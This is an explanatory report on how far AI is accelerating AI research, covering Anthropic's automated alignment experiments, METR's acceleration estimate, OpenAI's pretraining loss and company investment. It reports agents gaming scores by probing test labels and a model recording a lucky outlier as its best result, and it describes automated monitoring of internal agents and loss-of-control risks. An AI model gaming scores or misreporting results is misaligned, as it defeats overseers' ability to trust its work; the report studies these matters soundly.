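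The agents developed their methods on chat data, and the methods did not always work on other tasks. The best one scored 94% on mathematics but only 47% on coding. The second best worked on mathematics but made coding worse. The models in the experiment were also very small by current standards. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, they gained half a point. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes this gain as within the noise. The researchers suspect that their set-up was at fault, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's preferences. Anthropic's shorter account calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but the paper identifies it as one that scored 78% in the original experiment, so it is unclear how the 97% method would have done on Sonnet 4.

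The agents cheated here too, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the weak teacher. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says its researchers detected and disqualified such entries. These cases illustrate why a person, or at least a very well-designed test, needs to confirm a high score from an automated researcher.

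A later project did better at full scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to reduce misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety benchmarks. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Anthropic cautions that the failures it studied were narrow, and that it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The agents also mostly refined methods already in the research literature. Still, the result suggests that the failure on Sonnet 4 reflected the limits of one early attempt. In both projects, though, the agents could improve their methods only because they could use a score to see which ones worked.

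### Research taste and the next-step test

Much of research has no such score, and somebody has to judge what looks promising. To test how well Claude does this, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model had done badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

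Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like, and in a footnote they give results for 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

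They ran this second set to check for bias in the judge, and it showed that the judge was not simply favouring other Claude models. It also helps to interpret the 64%. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, and a model won 64% of one kind and 20% of the other, it would match the researchers overall only if the researchers went astray at about two thirds of their decisions. It is hard to believe that good researchers go wrong that often, though this is an illustration, not an estimate, because most real decisions fall somewhere between the two extremes.

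The judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. Knowing the outcome makes almost any alternative look better if the choice led to a detour, and worse if it succeeded. Hindsight may therefore explain some of the difference between 64% and 20%.

The improvement between models is better evidence, because they all faced the same moments. There were only 129 moments, and the rise from 51% to 64% is about twice its standard error if one treats the two results as independent, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Together, the two sets suggest that Claude could be useful as a second opinion when an investigation has gone wrong. But researchers don't know at the time which of their decisions are bad, and someone who always took Claude's advice would abandon many good ones.

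Choosing a next step is also a narrower skill than choosing what to investigate. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, came closer to testing the broader skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. They estimate that human experts get this right 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models they tested from the year up to the summer of 2026, got it right 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. The test has only 92 pairs, and experts' preferences are noisy, since they agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. Even so, the result fits the low score on the researchers' strong moves, and Favaro and Clark's view that people still have the advantage in choosing problems.

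Research taste includes knowing which results to trust, which Mythos Preview also had trouble with. After one task to speed up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic reports that the model then recorded an outlier as a "NEW BEST", although it had noted a slower time as the stable result.

### The three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures, without giving dates or probabilities. In one, progress stalls, perhaps because AI doesn't develop research taste or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, they expect large changes as today's models spread. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. In the project's first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities.

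The essay includes this future "for completeness" but treats it as unlikely, because every capability Anthropic can measure has followed the same curve and Anthropic has not yet seen that curve flatten. That argument is weaker than it sounds because several of the measures are percentages, which have to level off as they approach 100%. The essay also reports that models have already exhausted some of the benchmarks. A test on which models get nearly full marks can't show whether the underlying ability is still growing quickly.

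Anthropic's essay presents compounding efficiency gains as the likely future, with AI doing much of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. It suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. None of the essay's data show a gain close to that size. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold increase, and the essay accepts that Amdahl's law would limit the overall pace.

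The remaining possibility is full recursive self-improvement, which Favaro and Clark call plausible if the technical trends continue. The supply of compute would then set the pace of progress, and people would mostly oversee and check the work. Favaro and Clark are least certain about how safe this would be. Models might find new ways to align their successors with human intentions, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. But the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Favaro and Clark expect everyday life to change more slowly than the laboratory, since even a very intelligent system would need decades to learn the effects of taking a drug for decades.

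### What the critics disputed

The technical critics in June mostly accepted Anthropic's figures but disputed their importance. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that the progress was real but wrote that the company had shown only faster coding, under full human control. He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do anything a person can, will require new ideas and not just better code. He was willing to say that recursive self-improvement had arrived only in the sense that AI is a useful coding tool, which is a much less demanding definition than Anthropic's.

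Marcus's description fits the figures on merged code very well. It fits the AI safety project less well, because the agents proposed methods, tested them and abandoned the ones that failed. Wen and colleagues report that some agents succeeded with approaches they had expected to fail. Writing code is different from inventing methods, but Claude did some of both. Its inventions were modest, however, and improving a score on a small, well-defined problem is far from devising something like the Transformer.

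Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the growth in AI-written code suggests a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". *RSI Is the New AGI* reported doubts about the timing. Arun Rao of UCLA expected self-improving AI to take longer than Anthropic does, and Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and compute. These views count against Favaro and Clark's warning that full self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, but they do not contradict the pair's statement that it has not arrived.

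The essay already raises several of the technical objections. It makes the point about lines of code in its main text, and it acknowledges in footnotes that employees may overestimate their productivity, that the training-code result is not a real-world speed-up, and that the models usually lose to a researcher's strong moves. The footnotes do not address the reliance on mostly internal data. Anthropic has released the code and data for the AI safety project, so outsiders can repeat it. They cannot examine the employees' coding sessions or the sample of detours, both of which Claude judged.

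The figures may still be right, but readers can't test other explanations for them, such as employees learning which tasks suit Claude. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how people received the figures. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. When Scientific American asked about criticism that Anthropic had overstated what its systems can do, the company did not answer.

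### From faster work to faster progress

Olson claims that self-improvement is the next big step in AI. The most useful figure for judging that claim would be how much AI's help has sped up the improvement of the models themselves. Favaro and Clark don't give one, but Anthropic had addressed the question two months earlier in the system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards its models need, requires it to judge whether a model could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic found that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the earlier period from the recent one.

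Anthropic concluded that AI was not the main cause. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had worked without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. Some employees had claimed that Mythos Preview made major research contributions on its own, but when the company followed up, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

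Anthropic also estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the overall pace of progress, because promising ideas still need compute for testing at scale. It thought that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research considers that far too reassuring. In its rough model, the pace of research rises with the speed of labour to the power of 0.55, and research accounts for about two thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs supplying the rest. If everyone at Anthropic worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and a productivity gain of 5.3 times would double it. Redwood Research's own guess is a productivity gain of 1.55 times, which would speed up AI progress by just under a fifth under the same formula.

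In June, the month of the essay, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its next model, Mythos 5, that the model remained "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at automated AI research. This is compatible with Favaro and Clark's claim that AI is already speeding up AI development, as long as the speed-up is moderate. Olson had good reason to think such companies were heading toward self-improvement, since Anthropic had handed most of its coding and a growing share of its experiments to Claude. But by the company's account, people were still responsible for the advances behind its best model that spring.

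## Later measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

From August to October 2026, METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a fairly direct test of the step Olson described in July.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

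Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025.

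Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends. The new rate is a little over 1.9 times the old one, and METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio.

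That interval covers only one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other choices give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have trailed its competitors in 2025, in which case some of its recent gains came from catching up and 1.4 is nearer the truth. Or the competitors may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would inflate the earlier scores and make later growth look too slow.

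The result also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's latest system card, to 1.9.

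In its overall judgement, METR allows for more error than the confidence interval does, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The team was not unanimous, since *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the finding of a doubling to "most" of the METR staff who worked on it.

Salvaggio is only partly right that Anthropic commissioned the report. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR. But METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. It did use free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. In May, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, although METR agreed with that conclusion based on other evidence.

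Anthropic's control over publication is a bigger problem. The company could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose the removal and freely share its highest-level conclusions. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it. According to Globaia, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The assessment was also meant to cover how Anthropic splits its compute between safety and capabilities work, but the company cancelled that part before METR could reach a finding.

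Anthropic's August risk report suggests how much the missing material can matter. The public version described a significant speed-up of research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

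The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

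METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about the number. If the effects of the different causes multiply, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling, or 2 to the power of 0.8), and everything else increases that speed by about 15%.

According to Lorica, the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It could still have come from new ideas from people, better data or changes in what the company chose to work on. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, so outsiders can't judge how well the team ruled out these other explanations.

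The timing makes it harder to attribute all of the faster rise in benchmark scores to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that divides the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of each kind Claude does. According to Globaia, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. "Leading" means that Claude takes a high-level request and does most of the task before a person approves the result. Benchmark scores had begun to rise faster in October 2025, when Claude could have contributed almost only as an assistant.

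METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but says AI has since become the main cause. This is plausible, but it means that AI's contribution grew while the others faded, and a line fitted to benchmark scores can't show this shift.

Doubling the overall rate of progress would also require researchers to get far more done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, set out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of earlier progress and training runs kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

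Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple the pace of progress. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra therefore puts the present speed-up at about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, which is far more useful than having ten times as many colleagues.

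Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for her own figure. But her figure starts from METR's estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate. Anyone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers now do ten days' work in a day also has a reason to doubt the doubling, AI's share of it, or the assumption that labour and compute matter equally.

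### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. Before a developer teaches a language model to hold a conversation or use tools, it trains the model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

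In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should use this number to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Many tokens in a program are easy to guess, so a modest change in the average can mean a large improvement on the difficult ones.

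The record covers 13 models, all scored on the same text, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

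The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is so flat, and it does not mean that AI as a whole started improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models, which this measure misses. Pretraining began to contribute again in 2026, which accounts for part of that year's change.

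Loss is also not evidence of who or what improved the model. OpenAI could have used much more compute or better data, moved its best people back to pretraining, or found better algorithms with or without help from AI. Researchers have long observed that each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute, so with steady growth in compute, the decline would normally slow. A sudden steepening therefore suggests a jump in compute, better methods or both. Better methods could come from automated research, but people found many of them before AI agents existed.

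Some of the steepening may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for that. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the ratio. That change would not explain a fall among models released in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

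Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which implies that AI's largest effects on pretraining are still to come. The February change came well before 2027, and before AI had started producing a large share of new mathematics.

### OpenAI's account of its own research

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028.

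These dates support Olson's claim that self-improvement has become a stated aim, and they are more explicit than anything in Anthropic's June essay. But OpenAI says its reasons for automating research do not necessarily mean that rapid recursive self-improvement is something to pursue.

Researchers at OpenAI often run several agents at once, and they write code faster and run more experiments than before. They also give the agents harder tasks, and the agents succeed at them more often. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) added measures of the value of agent use relative to labour costs and how researchers divide their time, as well as a company version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index matters most, because it measures what the research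 produces.

Spending on agents is growing much faster than any plausible estimate of research progress. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson reports that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That rate will not last long, since it would mean growth of about 4,000-fold in a year. OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual cost differs from this figure. Researchers who pay nothing for an extra agent will also use it for jobs of little value, so the average benefit per dollar probably falls as use grows.

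### Why researchers' own estimates are unreliable

Benchmark scores and loss are imperfect measures, but they don't depend on people's estimates of their own productivity. In an experiment in early 2025, METR compared 16 software developers' estimates of how much AI affected the time their tasks took with the time the tasks actually took. On average, the developers overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has both surveyed people and run a field experiment on them using the same measure.

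Models have improved a lot since then, and the gap may have changed. METR ran another experiment in late 2025, but such trials are becoming harder to interpret. People choose different work when they have AI, so a fixed list of tasks may not match what they would do either with or without it. The trials may also become more expensive, as doing the same work without AI takes more and more extra effort.

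METR's survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 provides newer but weaker evidence. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, which METR tentatively explains by saying that they knew about the earlier overestimate and corrected for it.

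METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. Another respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the quantity of work had increased more than its value.

Anthropic's own surveys had the same weakness. METR judged that the survey in the February risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. METR recommended asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who might answer more objectively.

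A calculation based on code output doesn't rely on self-reports, but it needs strong assumptions. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. He concluded that coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. His estimate assumes that a line of code is as good, and as concise, as it was before 2025. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the true gain, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

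### Amodei's forecast and what people still review

In January 2026, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would take over most or nearly all of software development within six to twelve months, so by January 2027 at the latest. Dagens PS repeated the forecast.

If software development means writing code, he was right about "most" well before the deadline. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. But the job is broader, and Epoch AI has listed 62 tasks at frontier developers. According to Globaia's summary of the list, AI now typically leads in writing and reviewing code, launching training runs and generating training data. People still decide what to work on, what to release and how to divide compute. Epoch AI rated no task as fully automated, though it calls its ratings best guesses.

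Anthropic's larger index shows a similar pattern. In August 2026, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but it led only 26% and fully automated none of it. Although Claude helps produce these ratings, they matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time.

Human approval matters when it catches real errors. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests on SWE-bench Verified. Recent models may do better, but code that passes a test is still not always code that others want to keep. The evidence up to December does not support Amodei's forecast on its stronger reading, in which AI does nearly all of the job from start to finish.

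People also see much less of the work than the word "review" suggests. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and people look at the ones it blocks. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer, according to Globaia. Code that Anthropic merges goes through separate checks, but nobody can follow most of what the agents do.

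### A jump in pace or a loop

Salvaggio thinks these measurements provide little evidence about recursive self-improvement. Developers increasingly train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding, and benchmarks mostly contain the same kind of problem. Models can therefore get much better at tests, and at writing code, without getting better at the rest of research.

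Salvaggio supports this with a study from the summer of 2026. Its researchers took questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked agents to investigate them without seeing the papers. The people who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had clearly failed.

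An earlier acceleration also fits his argument. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived, on three of its four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training had not focused on that setting. The acceleration shows that a new training method can speed up progress without AI having done the research behind it. METR's baseline period includes the arrival of reasoning models, so the doubling it found is in addition to some of that earlier speedup.

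But METR claimed only that progress had doubled on well-specified tasks, and Salvaggio's objection doesn't refute that. Salvaggio also underestimates how much of AI development has a clear score, such as pretraining loss or the speed of training code. An agent that is hopeless at open-ended research could still make the next model considerably better by improving those scores. The objection is stronger against the full form, where nobody would be available to notice that a whole approach had failed.

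Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. This is worrying, but METR also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it might have missed some, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Benjamin Todd, one of several forecasters whose reactions Mowshowitz collected, extrapolated Anthropic's automation index and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Claude's share rose by an average of five points a month between March and August, so a straight-line projection does reach 100% in late 2027. Even at 100%, a person would still approve every result, because the index distinguishes leading a task from fully automating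 it. The last tasks may also be the hardest to hand over.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, put METR's result into its own forecasting model. Three months earlier, even its most bullish author had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. According to Globaia, all six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that could write all of an AI developer's code and match the research taste of its best staff. They call the analysis highly preliminary.

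Much of the disagreement is about whether the pace of progress jumped once or keeps rising because each gain speeds up the next. If the pace stays at its present rate, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress by the old standard, while the AI Futures model gives four to five years' worth if it keeps rising. Three writers at the publication Scheme pointed out that METR's data fit both possibilities. They suggested that one larger training run might account for the jump, which would make the real speed-up 1.2 to 1.5 and delay superintelligence from 2027 to around 2030. METR is confident that compute growth is not the explanation, which counts against their suggestion, but its published data can't settle the question.

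Even a loop of this kind would not be full recursive self-improvement as long as people ran it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told it of "signs of life". At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. AI would have to do all of this well enough to produce a better successor, and the company would have to let it. More capable models could gain this ability, but a company could stop requiring human approval before then if waiting for it took too long.

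## What OpenAI, Anthropic and start-ups are investing in self-improving AI

Dagens PS gave no sum for the "large resources" that Olson described, and no company appears to publish a budget for this work. Outsiders can look instead at stated goals, staff, compute and investors' money. Anthropic has come closest to giving a figure by disclosing in an October 2026 stock market filing how much it spends on compute to develop its models.

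### OpenAI's dated goals

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and offered the 2028 goal instead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. By March 2026 the automated researcher was OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

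When the first date arrived, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". Hannasdotter (2026) reports in *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* ("AI gives birth to AI, while agents beg for money to 'survive'") that Altman repeated this at the company's developer conference a few weeks later.

OpenAI chose the target, defined it and measured whether it had met it, so the announcement is weak evidence on its own. The definition seems to have stayed fairly stable. In both March and September, an intern meant a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. But Heaven describes the planned intern as "autonomous", while OpenAI's September definition says it works "under human direction".

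In OpenAI's own data for the first seven months of 2026, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. The intern presumably needs quite a lot of help on a task of several days. Human interns do too, so the announcement is believable if the word "intern" is taken literally.

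OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is also more modest than some reports suggest. In June, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star, described OpenAI as predicting that recursive self-improvement would arrive by that date. In September, OpenAI described the planned researcher as working under human supervision and wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. An AI that does most of the research under human supervision would meet the company's goal but not the strict definition.

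It is harder to say how much OpenAI is spending to get there, because the $1.4 trillion of compute plans covered in the October 2025 livestream are for running ChatGPT as well as research. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Agents often repeat or waste work, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI has quadrupled its research staff. Still, OpenAI is clearly doing more than experimenting with the idea if it lets the typical researcher use that much computing.

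In July, Schlak (2026) reported in Der Spiegel's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that OpenAI was also advertising for a specialist in preventing harm from self-improving systems, at a salary of $295,000 to $445,000. The salary is trivial for OpenAI, but the advertisement suggests that the company thinks the problem is close enough to need someone working on it now.

### Anthropic's filing and its pitch to investors

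On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that American companies must file before they sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the company spent about $9.7 billion on compute for model research and development in the first half of the year. That was about 60% of its $16.29 billion revenue for the period.

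This figure is the best available substitute for a self-improvement budget, but it covers all of the company's model development, including experiments that people designed and training runs that would have happened anyway. For compute, it is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. It also leaves out salaries.

Press accounts of the filing also disagree. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report, puts compute and infrastructure costs at 48% of revenue in the same six months. That would be about $7.8 billion in total, less than Garfinkle's figure for research and development alone. Either the writers counted compute differently or one of them misread the filing. Both accounts indicate spending in the billions of dollars every half-year, but the $9.7 billion is not a precise figure.

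Anthropic's future commitments are far larger, at $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure, under contracts that in some cases last 20 years, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The company wrote in the filing that its ability to build frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The gap may come from two items that Forlini lists separately, $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic and up to $120.5 billion for compute from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Adding both to her total gives about $790 billion to $810 billion.

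Outsiders can't tell how much of this capacity will go to research. Customers will use much of it, and Anthropic can move chips between research and customer use as demand changes. The commitments therefore show that Anthropic expects to need vastly more compute, which it would need even without self-improving AI.

Anthropic's description of its strategy is better evidence of intent. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", the company's phrase in June for agents that build and train models themselves. By his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. In its June essay, Anthropic mostly emphasized uncertainty, writing that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable". A company can plan for something uncertain, but this emphasis is very different from what Anthropic told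 investors.

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the economics in a video for prospective investors in November. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, transcribed parts of it. Brown's central idea is the "compute multiplier", a discovery that lets the company get more out of the chips it has:

effective compute = physical compute × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × …

Each m is the multiplier from one discovery. With a multiplier of 4, a company can build a model that used to need 100 units of compute with only 25, or use all 100 to build a model that would previously have needed 400. If it then finds a second multiplier, of 2, that works independently of the first, it can use 100 units to build a model that would originally have needed 800.

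Brown told investors that multipliers "build on each other", but progress accelerates only if each discovery also makes the next one come sooner. Brown said this could happen as the company approaches recursive self-improvement, because Claude could find multipliers "entirely by itself" and their number would grow "faster and faster". Such acceleration would require returns to research above 1, and existing estimates are too uncertain to establish that they are that high.

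His best example is from engineering. Getting Claude to run on a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026 Claude Mythos got it running on AMD chips in three days, with almost no human help. That doesn't mean it runs efficiently on them, and Anthropic had already adapted its software to three other families, which must have made the fourth easier. But this kind of work relieves a real constraint, because a company that can use any chip on the market has more compute to choose from.

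Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported, and Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares. That brought it about $79 billion before fees. With the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it already had, Anthropic has around $210 billion, which is well under half of its compute commitments. The rest has to come from revenue or new investors.

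Only part of that money was for self-improving AI, because the buyers were also paying for a company whose revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year.

### Start-ups

Start-ups have much less money, but it is easier to see what they are spending it on. Recursive Superintelligence aims to build self-improving AI and has no established product to fund alongside that work. Its co-founders include Richard Socher, who also runs the AI company You.com, and Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia. In January, Socher told Axios that "AI is code, and AI can code", and said that closing the loop, so that AI improves itself, could automate the scientific method.

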